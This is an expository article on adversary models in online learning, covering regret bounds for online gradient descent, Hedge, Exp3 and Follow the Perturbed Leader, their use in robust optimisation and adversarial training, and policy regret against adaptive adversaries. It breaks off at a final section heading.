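# Adversary models in online learning and their use in robust optimisation and adversarial training

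## Online learning, regret and robust optimisation

Online learning is the study of algorithms that make decisions in rounds and find out how good each decision was only after making it. In each round the algorithm, called the learner, picks an action and incurs a loss. The theory does not assume that the losses follow any probability distribution, and an opponent may choose them to do as much harm as possible. Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical programming that deals with a single decision in a problem where some of the numbers are uncertain. The decision has to work for every value those numbers might take. If the worst case is treated as an opponent's move, a robust problem becomes a game between an algorithm that chooses decisions and an algorithm that chooses the uncertain numbers, and online learning supplies methods for playing it.

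### The repeated game

A round t of the game has four steps:

1. The learner commits to a decision xₜ from a fixed set K.
2. The adversary, which is whatever generates the losses, chooses a loss function fₜ on K.
3. The learner pays fₜ(xₜ).
4. The learner receives some feedback about fₜ.

The learner always commits to xₜ without knowing fₜ. Adversary models differ in how much the adversary may know about xₜ when it chooses fₜ, and the guarantees depend on this.

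*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains why regret guarantees require restrictions on the losses and the decision set K. If losses could be arbitrarily large, the adversary could impose a huge loss in the first round and much smaller ones afterwards, so the learner could never recover. If K were infinite and had no structure, the adversary could assign a high loss to every decision the learner tries and zero loss to other decisions. The standard setting therefore assumes that K is a bounded convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) and that the losses are bounded convex functions (ones whose graph never rises above its chords).

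Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, starts from a small guessing game. In each round an opponent secretly picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses xₜ, and the learner pays (xₜ − yₜ)². No learner can promise a small total loss here, since the opponent may jump about at will. The yardstick has to take the difficulty of the sequence into account, and the usual one is regret:

Regret = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − min over x in K of Σₜ fₜ(x)

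Both sums run over all T rounds. The subtracted sum is the total loss of the single decision that, in hindsight, would have been best to use in every round. In the guessing game, that decision is the mean of all the opponent's numbers. A learner that always guesses the mean of the numbers so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence. After 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 41.

A useful guarantee bounds the regret by something that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret (regret divided by T) goes to zero. If the average regret stayed at 0.1, some fixed decision would beat the learner by 0.1 a round on average, however long the game went on. Algorithms whose average regret vanishes are called "no-regret". A no-regret learner may still do badly on a sequence where every fixed decision does badly. Orabona traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote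 about one-off decisions in 1951, and to James Hannan, who extended it to repeated games in 1957 with a randomised algorithm.

Step 4 has two main versions. Under full information, the learner sees the whole function fₜ, so it knows the loss of every decision it could have made. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler learns only about the machine he plays. A bandit learner has to use some rounds to try actions that look poor, in case they are better than they look.

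### Three learning algorithms

The rule from the guessing game, to play whatever would have been best so far, is called follow the leader. It does not work in general. In Orabona's counterexample, K is the interval from −1 to 1 and the losses are zₜx, with slopes zₜ of −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. After the first round, the best decision so far is always the end of the interval where the next loss is highest. Follow the leader therefore plays 1 when the slope is 1 and −1 when the slope is −1, so its loss is 1 in every round after the first, while the constant decision 0 has a loss of 0 in every round.

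**Online gradient descent (OGD)** avoids this by moving a little at a time.

1. Start at any point x₁ of K.
2. In round t, play xₜ and compute the gradient gₜ of fₜ at xₜ.
3. Step to xₜ − ηgₜ, where η is a fixed step size. If that point lies outside K, move to the nearest point of K. The result is xₜ₊₁.

Let D be the diameter of K, the largest distance between two of its points, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the gradients. With step size η = D/(G√T), OGD has regret of at most GD√T on every sequence of convex losses. This step size requires knowing T in advance. Hazan avoids this by using step size D/(G√t) in round t, which raises the bound only to 1.5 GD√T. He also shows that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order GD√T, even if the losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. OGD is therefore optimal up to a constant for general convex losses.

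In the counterexample above, with 10,000 rounds, D = 2 and G = 1, the step size is 0.02. OGD starts at 0 and then alternates between −0.01 and 0.01. Its total loss is about 100, compared with about 10,000 for follow the leader. The general bound is 200.

OGD needs a set in which it can take small steps, which a finite list of actions does not allow. Hazan shows that a deterministic learner choosing from such a list cannot guarantee sublinear regret. With two actions, the adversary can predict the learner's choice in each round and assign a loss of 1 to it and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while the better action has lost at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random.

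**Hedge** does this with exponential weights.

1. Give each of the N actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw one action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the losses appear, multiply the weight of each action by exp(−ε × its loss).

For losses between 0 and 1, Hazan's bound implies an expected regret of at most εT + (ln N)/ε. Setting ε = √(ln N / T) makes this 2√(T ln N). The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as Hedge is given more actions. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 a round.

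Hedge needs full information, because step 3 uses the loss of every action. Exp3, its bandit version, estimates the losses instead. It divides the loss of the chosen action by the probability of choosing it, and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are right on average. Orabona proves an expected regret of at most √(2NT ln N) for Exp3 against an adversary that fixes all its losses before play begins. In the same example, where Exp3 sees one loss per round instead of ten, this bound is about 679, a little over twice the bound for Hedge. The ratio between the bounds grows with the square root of N.

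Keeping a weight for every action is impractical when the actions are, say, all the routes through a road network, since their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. **Follow the Perturbed Leader (FPL)**, due to Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, avoids listing the actions. It requires linear losses, where decision x has loss fₜ·x for a vector fₜ, and a solver that can minimise a linear function over K.

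1. In round t, draw a noise vector pₜ uniformly from the cube [0, 1/η]ⁿ.
2. Play the x in K that minimises (f₁ + … + fₜ₋₁ − pₜ)·x.

This is follow the leader with noise added to the record of past losses, which smooths out the abrupt changes in decision that made the original method fail. The set K need not be convex. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) restates the guarantee for rewards, and the same bound holds for losses. With η = √(D₁/(RAT)), the expected regret is at most 2√(D₁RAT). Here D₁ is the diameter of K, measured by the sum of absolute coordinate differences, R is the largest absolute value of the loss, and A is the largest sum of absolute entries in a loss vector.

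The three algorithms differ in their use of randomness. OGD is deterministic, so the same past always leads to the same next decision. FPL draws fresh noise in every round. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2021) points out that Hedge has both a deterministic and a randomised form. The form above draws an action at random. If the actions can be averaged, as numerical forecasts can, the learner can instead play their weighted average without drawing anything. The distinction matters because the usual proofs for FPL and for sampled Hedge rely on the loss in a round being independent of the learner's draw in that round.

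### Deciding for the worst case

Suppose a farmer has to supply 10 units of protein from two feeds. Feed A costs 2 per kilo and feed B costs 3, and each contains 1 unit of protein per kilo. With x₁ kilos of A and x₂ kilos of B, the problem is a linear programme:

minimise 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 10 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, with a₁ = a₂ = 1

The answer is 10 kilos of A, at a cost of 20. If the protein content of A can be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, this plan supplies only 6 units in the worst case. The robust problem requires the constraint to hold for every a₁ in that range, which here means it must hold at 0.6. At that value, protein costs 3.33 a unit from A and 3 from B, so the farmer should switch entirely to B, buying 10 kilos for 30, instead of buying extra A.

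The problem with its parameters fixed is the nominal problem, the range of parameter values is the uncertainty set U, and the version that must hold throughout U is the robust counterpart. In general form it reads

minimise over x in X the maximum over u in U of f(x, u)

where the decision player x picks the solution and the noise player u picks the parameters. Constraints fit into this form as well. Fix a budget for the farmer, and let f(x, u) be the shortfall in protein, 10 − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂. A safe plan within the budget exists exactly when the min-max value is zero or less, and one finds the smallest such budget by repeated halving. Ben-Tal and colleagues use this reduction for robust programmes in general.

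How conservative a worst-case criterion is depends on the size of U. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, report a guarantee for linear constraints whose coefficients have independent, zero-mean errors of bounded size. If U is an ellipsoid of radius Ω, scaled to those errors, the robust solution violates the constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is about 1% for Ω = 3. Their example is a portfolio of ten assets, based on 300 monthly returns. The exact model, which minimises the probability of losing money for a given expected return, lowered that probability by at most two or three percentage points compared with the better robust portfolios. It took 5.2 hours to solve eight instances, while 600 robust problems took under ten minutes. When Bertsimas and colleagues perturbed the returns at random by up to 2%, some robust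 portfolio beat the exact one every time. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical.

### Why the robust counterpart can be harder

The farmer's robust problem was still a linear programme, because the worst value of a₁ was obvious. Let both protein contents vary together instead, with (a₁, a₂) anywhere in a disc of radius 0.4 around (1, 1). The worst point of the disc now depends on the mix of feeds, and the constraint becomes

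x₁ + x₂ − 0.4 √(x₁² + x₂²) ≥ 10

The best plan is to buy about 12.3 kilos of A and 2.7 of B, at a cost of 32.8. Splitting the purchase helps because the two contents cannot both be at their lowest at once. But the constraint contains the length of a vector, which a linear programming solver cannot handle. The problem is now a second-order cone programme, in which constraints may bound the length of a linear expression by another linear expression.

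The same thing happens higher up. Semidefinite programmes, in which a symmetric matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues, form a larger class still, with slower solvers. Beyond them lie the NP-hard problems, for which no algorithm runs in polynomial time on all instances unless P = NP. Bertsimas and colleagues collect the main cases:

| Nominal problem | Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart |
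|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polyhedron | Linear |
| Linear | Ellipsoid | Second-order cone |
| Convex quadratic or second-order cone | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite |
| Convex quadratic or second-order cone | Polyhedron, or several ellipsoids intersected | NP-hard in general |
| Semidefinite | Ellipsoid or polyhedron | NP-hard in general |

Whether a robust problem is tractable depends on the inner problem, the search for the worst u against a given x. If the constraint is linear and the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, the inner problem is a linear programme, and duality allows it to be incorporated into the outer problem. For a quadratic constraint, the inner problem maximises a convex function, which is normally intractable. The S-lemma gives an exact semidefinite reformulation when the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid, but this generally fails for an intersection of several ellipsoids.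 *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) describes one exception, a semidefinite reformulation for second-order cone constraints that still holds for such an intersection, provided that the ellipsoids have a particular form and do not outnumber the rows of the uncertain matrix.

Ellipsoidal uncertainty makes a linear programme only a little harder to solve in practice. *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (2025) bounds the work needed to test the feasibility of such a programme by (mn)^O(mn) arithmetic operations, for m constraints and n variables. This is only an upper bound, however, and a third of the 600 portfolio problems, which took about a second each on average, were of this type. Discrete problems can become hard under much simpler uncertainty. Finding a shortest path is easy, but if there are two possible sets of road lengths, finding the path that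 minimises the longer of its two possible lengths is already NP-hard.

### Adversarial training as a robust problem

Machine learning has its own version of the min-max problem. A small, carefully chosen change to an image, perhaps too small for a person to notice, can make a well-trained neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network on inputs altered to raise its loss. Pokutta and Xu write it as

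minimise over w the maximum over δ₁, …, δₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ l(yᵢ, φ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ))

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n training examples with their labels, φ(w, ·) is the prediction of a network with weights w, and l is the loss. The weights correspond to the decision x, and the alterations δᵢ correspond to u. The uncertainty set contains the alterations the attacker may make, such as all those that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount.

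The formula is the same as before, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, and the attacker's problem is not concave in the alterations. No row of the table applies, and Pokutta and Xu call the exact problem intractable, so practitioners rely on heuristics.

### Solving the problem by playing it

Online learning can be used to solve a robust optimisation problem by simulating a game between two learners. In round t, one learner chooses a decision xₜ and the other chooses parameters uₜ. Their losses are f(xₜ, uₜ) and −f(xₜ, uₜ), respectively. Since f is known, both can have full information. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the average of x₁, …, x_T. If f is convex in x and concave in u, and both learners have vanishing average regret, this average approaches an optimal robust decision. Pokutta and Xu call the method imaginary play.

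Averaging can be necessary for convergence. Orabona runs two copies of OGD on f(x, u) = (x − 5)(u − 5), with both variables between −10 and 10 and with shrinking steps. The solution is x = u = 5. When both players start at zero, their iterates circle this point without converging, while their averages converge to it.

Online learning can solve a robust optimisation problem without building the robust counterpart, which is harder to solve than the nominal problem. In the approach of Ben-Tal and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chooses the parameters, and an existing solver for the nominal problem returns a decision. A robust quadratic programme then requires solving many ordinary quadratic programmes instead of a semidefinite programme. They propose one algorithm based on online gradient descent (OGD) and another based on follow the perturbed leader (FPL). Both give the solver the learner's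 current move before it returns a decision. This is harmless with OGD, but in FPL the move contains the noise the learner has just drawn, and Pokutta and Xu give a small example in which the averaged decision never becomes robust.

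## What the adversary sees before it moves

In the repeated game, the learner commits to an action before the adversary chooses a loss function. If the learner randomises, this can mean that it has only fixed its probabilities, or that it has already drawn its action, which the adversary may be able to see. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, remark that the usual presentation hides what information the adversary may use. The order of moves also varies between papers. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, have the adversary assign its losses before the player draws an action, while in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) both sides move at the same time. In both versions the adversary cannot see the current draw. If the learner draws first, authors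 need to specify whether the adversary sees the draw.

### Three kinds of information

Pokutta and Xu separate the learner's private randomness from the rest of its algorithm. In round t the learner receives a random variable ξₜ, which is independent of everything else in the game, including the random variables of other rounds. It then plays

xₜ = L(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, ξₜ)

where L is a fixed rule and yₜ is the adversary's move in round t. The learner pays f(xₜ, yₜ), so choosing yₜ amounts to choosing the loss function fₜ. In FPL, ξₜ is the noise vector. In Hedge, it is the random number that decides which action comes up. A deterministic learner has a rule without ξₜ.

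Adversaries differ in which of these random variables can influence their moves:

- For an oblivious adversary, yₜ depends on none of them. It fixes the whole sequence before play begins.
- For an adaptive adversary, yₜ may depend on ξ₁, …, ξₜ₋₁ but is independent of ξₜ and everything after it. It can react to what the learner did in earlier rounds.
- For an anticipatory adversary, yₜ may depend on ξ₁, …, ξₜ. It can react to the learner's current action as well, and only future draws are hidden from it.

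An adversary need not use all it knows, so every oblivious adversary is also adaptive, and every adaptive one is also anticipatory.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. If he invests little, his trades have no measurable effect on prices, and the market is oblivious. A large fund moves prices, so the market it faces tomorrow depends on what it bought today and is adaptive. A dealer who sees the fund's order before quoting a price is anticipatory.

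All three types may know the learner's algorithm. Against Hedge, an adaptive adversary can compute the exact weights before each draw, because they depend only on past losses. It may know that the learner will choose a certain action with probability 0.9, but it has to move without knowing whether this happens. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assume a deterministic adaptive adversary, which can decide before the game how it will react to any series of actions, whereas an oblivious adversary fixes the losses themselves in advance.

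Hiding the current random draw from the adversary protects the learner only if the learner draws fresh noise every round. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) considers a version of FPL that draws its noise once, at the start, and reuses it in every round. On a sequence fixed in advance, this version has the same expected loss as one that draws new noise each time. But an adaptive adversary that watches the learner's decisions may eventually work out the noise, predict the next action, and force a large loss.

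### Why a best response can be anticipatory

Pokutta and Xu give four examples of how a sequence of moves can arise:

1. The adversary picks y₁, y₂, … arbitrarily, independently of the learner's randomness. This sequence is oblivious.
2. It computes yₜ from the earlier actions and moves, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁. This sequence is adaptive, since the earlier actions contain only earlier draws.
3. It computes yₜ from the same history and xₜ, and the learner is randomised. This sequence is anticipatory, because xₜ may depend on ξₜ and yₜ then does too.
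4. It computes yₜ from the same history and xₜ, but the learner is deterministic. This sequence is not anticipatory, since xₜ contains no current randomness.

The most important case is the best response, where the adversary solves an optimisation problem to find the worst move against the current action:

yₜ = the y that maximises f(xₜ, y)

An adversary that sees xₜ before choosing yₜ is anticipatory if the learner is randomised. If the learner is deterministic, seeing xₜ tells the adversary nothing it could not have worked out before the game. It can compute x₁ from the learner's algorithm, find the best response y₁, use this to compute x₂, and continue to round T. If the learner has a regret bound for every fixed sequence, the bound also covers the resulting sequence of best responses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point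 out for the same reason that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries is irrelevant for deterministic algorithms. The adversary cannot prepare this sequence against a randomised learner, because it would need to know the learner's random draws in advance.

A loss that depends on the current action does not by itself make the adversary anticipatory. All loss functions depend on the current action, unless every action costs the same. Arora and colleagues use a notation in which this is explicit. Their adversary prepares functions f₁, …, f_T in advance, and fₜ takes all the actions up to and including the current one as its input. The adversary is oblivious if fₜ ignores the first t − 1 of them:

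fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ) for all earlier actions x and x′

The difference from an anticipatory adversary is in how regret treats the actions the learner did not take. Suppose there are two actions and the learner loses 1 in each of T rounds, whichever it plays. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, fₜ equals 1 for every input, so the other action would also have lost 1, and the standard regret is zero. The same losses can be described as best responses, where the move yₜ is the name of the action the learner has drawn, and f(x, yₜ) is 1 if x = yₜ and 0 otherwise. Pokutta and Xu's regret keeps yₜ fixed when comparing actions, so the other action would have lost 0. The learner loses T under both descriptions, but under the second its regret is at least T/2.

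In robust optimisation, the right comparison keeps the adversary's moves fixed. Each move is a set of parameter values, and the comparison measures how well a single decision would have done on all the values that came up.

### Names in different papers

Most authors use "adaptive" or "non-oblivious" for an adversary that knows everything except the learner's current random draw. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire, 2016) is unusually explicit, defining an adaptive adversary as one that knows the entire history of play except the randomness the learner uses in round t. Other definitions list only the learner's past actions, which excludes the current draw without mentioning it. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) defines non-oblivious adversaries this way, and *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) does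 the same for adaptive ones. The 2023 paper also allows an oblivious adversary to choose its sequence at random, as long as it does so in advance.

*Private Online Prediction from Experts* (2022) and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) also let an adaptive adversary react to earlier choices. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) treats "adaptive" and "non-oblivious" as synonyms. *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (2024) uses the words differently, in a setting where nature draws the inputs at random and the adversary only supplies labels.

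| Source | Name | What the move in round t may depend on | Type as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokutta and Xu | Non-oblivious non-anticipatory (NONA) | Draws ξ₁ to ξₜ₋₁ | Adaptive, including oblivious |
| Pokutta and Xu | Anticipatory | Draws ξ₁ to ξₜ | Anticipatory |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | Adaptive | Whole history except the learner's randomness in round t | Adaptive |
| Plaut and colleagues | Adaptive | Results of randomisation in earlier rounds | Adaptive |
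| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Adaptive; they list "nonoblivious" and "reactive" as other authors' names | Actions in rounds 1 to t − 1 | Adaptive |
| Hutter and Poland | Adaptive | The learner's past decisions | Adaptive |
| Arora and colleagues | Adaptive | Nothing, but the functions fixed in advance take past and current actions as inputs | Adaptive |
| *Online Non-Convex Learning* | Non-oblivious | Past predictions | Adaptive |
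| *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* | Adaptive, non-oblivious | Past predictions | Adaptive |
| *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* | Adaptive | Past actions | Adaptive |
| *Private Online Prediction from Experts* | Adaptive | Past choices | Adaptive |
| *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* | Adaptive | Past choices, which set the distribution of the loss function | Adaptive |
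| *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* | Oblivious | The current input, through a labelling function fixed in advance | Oblivious |
| *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* | Semi-adaptive | The current input and a fixed number of recent ones | Oblivious |

The semi-adaptive adversary in the last row reacts to the data, but it counts as oblivious here because the data contain no information about the learner's draws. Among these sources, only Pokutta and Xu name an adversary that sees the current draw. A guarantee "against adaptive adversaries" therefore does not normally cover a best response to a randomised learner. A phrase like "fully adaptive" could be read either way, so whether it includes seeing the current draw depends on how the source defines it.

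### Weak and strong learners

Pokutta and Xu classify learners by the adversaries they can cope with. A learner has regret R(T, δ) against a class of adversaries if, for every sequence they can produce,

Σₜ f(xₜ, yₜ) − min over x of Σₜ f(x, yₜ) ≤ R(T, δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the learner's own draws. A weak learner has such a bound against adaptive adversaries, with R(T, δ)/T going to zero as T grows. A strong learner has one even against anticipatory adversaries. Every strong learner is also weak by this definition, but when Pokutta and Xu call a particular algorithm weak, they mean that it is not strong. "Weak online learner" has an unrelated meaning in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, where it comes from boosting, a way of combining predictors that are slightly better than guessing.

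Hedge can be weak or strong, depending on how it uses its weights. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain (1) and another always predicts a dry day (0), and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Hedge can pick a forecaster at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and repeat that forecast, or it can announce the weighted average of the two forecasts. If the rain forecaster has 70% of the weight and the day turns out dry, the sampled version loses 1 with probability 0.7, and the averaged version loses 0.7 for certain.

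A fractional forecast and a yes-or-no forecast drawn with that probability are the same in expectation, provided the outcome does not depend on the draw. Hutter and Poland use this to turn a regret bound for fractional forecasts into one for yes-or-no forecasts. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) does the same against an oblivious adversary.

If the adversary chooses the weather after hearing the forecast, it can make the sampled version of Hedge wrong every day. The learner then loses T while the better forecaster loses at most T/2, just as when a deterministic learner chooses between two actions. After 10,000 rounds the regret is at least 5,000. The same argument applies to any learner that has to announce 0 or 1. With N actions, an adversary that assigns a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the others forces a regret of at least T(1 − 1/N), which is 9,000 for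 ten actions over the same 10,000 rounds.

If the adversary cannot see the draw, Hedge's general bound of 2√(T ln N) limits the expected regret to 167. Hutter and Poland cite a sharper result for randomised Weighted Majority, a close relative of Hedge, when the losses are 0 or 1. Its leading term is √(L ln N), where L is the total loss of the best action. With L = 5,000 and N = 2, this is about 59. These bounds cover only the expected regret, but bad luck could hardly explain a regret of 5,000. Hutter and Poland give another bound for a learner that uses fresh randomness on a fixed sequence. If its expected total loss is about 5,000, the chance that its actual loss differs from this by more than 250 is less than 4%.

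The averaged version does much better against an adversary that hears the forecast. The adversary chooses a dry day when the forecast is above 0.5 and rain when it is below, so the learner loses at least 0.5 every day. But Hedge's bound on the weighted average of the losses holds for every sequence, including this one. The learner's total loss is therefore at most 167 more than the better forecaster's, which limits it to 5,167, compared with 10,000 for the sampled version.

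The proof for the sampled version is valid only if the losses are independent of the draw. If they depend on it, the proof fails at its last step, which replaces the loss of the drawn action with the weighted average of all the losses. For example, if rain has 70% of the weight and the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, the learner's loss is always 1, but the weighted average is 0.7 when the forecast is rain and 0.3 when it is not.

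The averaged version is not limited to this example. Let wᵢ be the weight of forecaster i and zᵢ his forecast. If the loss is convex in the forecast, then

f(Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, y) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ f(zᵢ, y) for every y

so the learner never pays more than the weighted average of the forecasters' losses. Pokutta and Xu therefore count averaged Hedge as a strong learner and sampled Hedge as a weak one.

### Is every deterministic learner strong?

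Pokutta and Xu suggest as a rule of thumb that, among algorithms that "work in the adversarial case", deterministic ones such as OGD are strong and those that inherently require randomness, such as FPL, are weak. They word this cautiously. The shortened version, "deterministic is strong, randomised is weak", is wrong because not every deterministic algorithm is strong, and not every randomised one is weak.

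The claim about deterministic algorithms follows from the best-response argument, but only for algorithms that already have a regret bound for every fixed sequence. Follow the leader has no such bound, and neither does any deterministic learner with a finite set of actions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* gives this as a reason to randomise against adaptive adversaries, but an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can do the same damage by working out all its choices in advance.

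Randomising over such a list does not produce a strong learner either, because the T/2 argument rules one out if the adversary can assign any losses between 0 and 1. A strong learner must be able to choose actions between those on the list.

Decisions between the two ends help only if the learner plays them. Suppose again that the learner chooses x from the interval from −1 to 1 and its loss is zₜx, where the adversary can choose any slope zₜ between −1 and 1. FPL always plays one of the two ends. An adversary that sees which end can set the slope to 1 or −1 so that the learner loses 1 in every round. The constant decision 0 has zero loss, so FPL's regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 10,000. In the same setting, OGD's regret is at most 200, even if the adversary sees every move.

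To fix FPL here, the learner can play the mean of FPL's distribution over actions in each round instead of drawing from it. The mean depends only on past losses, so this learner is deterministic. Because the losses are linear, its loss equals FPL's expected loss. The FPL bound from the previous section, which comes to 283 in this example, then holds whatever the adversary sees. Hutter and Poland describe this modification for FPL over a list of experts with linear or, more generally, convex losses. They suggest computing the probabilities by numerical integration or by drawing many samples.

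Sampling leaves a little randomness for an anticipatory adversary to exploit, but the amount shrinks as the number of draws grows. In the interval example, the average of M independent draws is typically within about 1/√M of the true mean. With 10,000 draws a round, the sampling error adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss per round, or 100 over the whole game.

A learner can also be both randomised and strong. Suppose OGD adds a random shift to each point before playing it, keeps the shifted point in K, and makes its updates from the unshifted points. If each shift has length at most D/√T, the shifts add at most GD/√T to the loss in each round and GD√T in total. The regret is then at most 2GD√T, even if the adversary sees every shift. This example is consistent with Pokutta and Xu's own wording, since OGD does not need the noise.

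Averaging therefore requires both the action set and the loss to be convex. The set has to contain the averages of its members, and the loss at an average must not exceed the average of the losses. If the loss is not convex, averaging can be worse than sampling. Suppose one expert always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, and the adversary sets the loss to 1 − |2x − 1| in every round, whatever the learner does. This loss is 0 at both ends of the interval and 1 in the middle. Neither expert ever loses anything, so Hedge keeps their weights equal. The sampled version also loses nothing, but the averaged version plays 0.5 and loses 1 in every round, for a total of T over T rounds.

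If the first condition fails, the learner may be unable to average its choices. For example, a driver who must choose between two roads cannot take half of each. If the adversary sets the traffic after seeing which road he has taken, it can force a regret of at least T/2 over T rounds, however he chooses.

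## Adversaries that react to past actions, and policy regret

An adaptive adversary cannot see the learner's current draw, so a randomised learner such as Hedge can keep its regret low against it. But when losses depend on earlier actions, a learner with low regret may still do much worse than it could have done. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and both have a loss of 1 if the learner played A in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A learner that always plays A has a total loss of 9,999 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is zero because B had the same loss as A in every round, even though always playing B would have led to a total loss of 0.

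### From regret to policy regret

In the notation of Arora and colleagues, where fₜ takes all the actions so far as its input, the standard regret is

Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over x of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x)

The second sum replaces only the current action and leaves the earlier ones as they were. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the actions the learner played while the learner secretly plays x. A learner can even keep its regret low by provoking the adversary into raising all the losses, as the one that always plays A does. They propose policy regret instead, which replaces the earlier actions too:

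Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over x of Σₜ fₜ(x, …, x)

The learner that always plays A has a policy regret of 9,999. Against an oblivious adversary, the two definitions agree.

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary works out in advance which action the learner is most likely to play first. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner began with the predicted action and 0 otherwise, so nothing the learner does after the first round changes its loss. With two actions, the learner begins with the predicted one with probability at least 1/2, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 4,999.5. Playing the other action throughout would have given a loss of 0. The learner's standard regret is still zero, because both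 actions have the same loss in any given round.

A less drastic adversary can target a particular algorithm. Exp3 computes its probabilities from its past actions and losses, so an adversary that has seen them can compute the probabilities too and set each action's loss equal to its current probability. Arora and colleagues report that the probabilities then converge to the uniform distribution, so with two actions Exp3 loses about 0.5 a round. If the learner always played the same action, the probability the adversary computes for that action would fall, and the learner's average loss would go to zero.

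Policy regret may look like a stricter version of standard regret, but a learner can have low policy regret and high standard regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that some adversaries make it impossible to keep both low. Their example, restated in losses, looks at the learner's last two actions:

- If they were the same, repeating that action costs 0.5 and changing it costs 0.
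- If they differed, every action costs 1.

With these numbers, a learner that plays A, A, B, B, A, A and so on loses 0.5 a round on average, as much as it would by never changing, and has no regret of either kind. Lowering the loss for repeating to 0.4 rules this out, because each change then adds a net loss of at least 0.2. A learner with low policy regret therefore has to repeat itself in almost every round. With the losses from its own play held fixed, always choosing one of the two actions would have lost at most about 0.2 a round, so the learner's standard regret is at least about 0.2T. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round has almost no standard regret, but it loses 0.6 a round, or about 6,000 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,000 for constant play.

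### Switching costs and limited memory

Since unbounded memory makes policy regret hopeless in general, researchers study adversaries whose reactions are limited. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues distinguish several kinds.

An oblivious adversary with **switching costs** fixes functions ℓₜ of the current action in advance, and the learner pays 1 more whenever it changes its action:

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = ℓₜ(xₜ) + 1 if xₜ ≠ xₜ₋₁, and ℓₜ(xₜ) otherwise

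An adversary with a **memory of m rounds** may use any loss function fₜ that depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Switching costs, such as the fixed commission an investor pays on every trade, require a memory of one round. Delayed losses, where the learner's current loss depends on what it did m rounds ago, require a memory of m rounds.

The table shows how the best achievable policy regret grows with T when the number of actions is fixed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The rates come from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, except for full information with a memory of one round, where they left a gap between √T and T^(2/3). *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) closed this gap with a lower bound of T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T).

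| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one round | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of m rounds, m at least 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unbounded memory | T | T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Some papers prove √T bounds for bandit algorithms against "adaptive" adversaries, but as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out, those bounds are for standard regret, so they do not contradict the last row.

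### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

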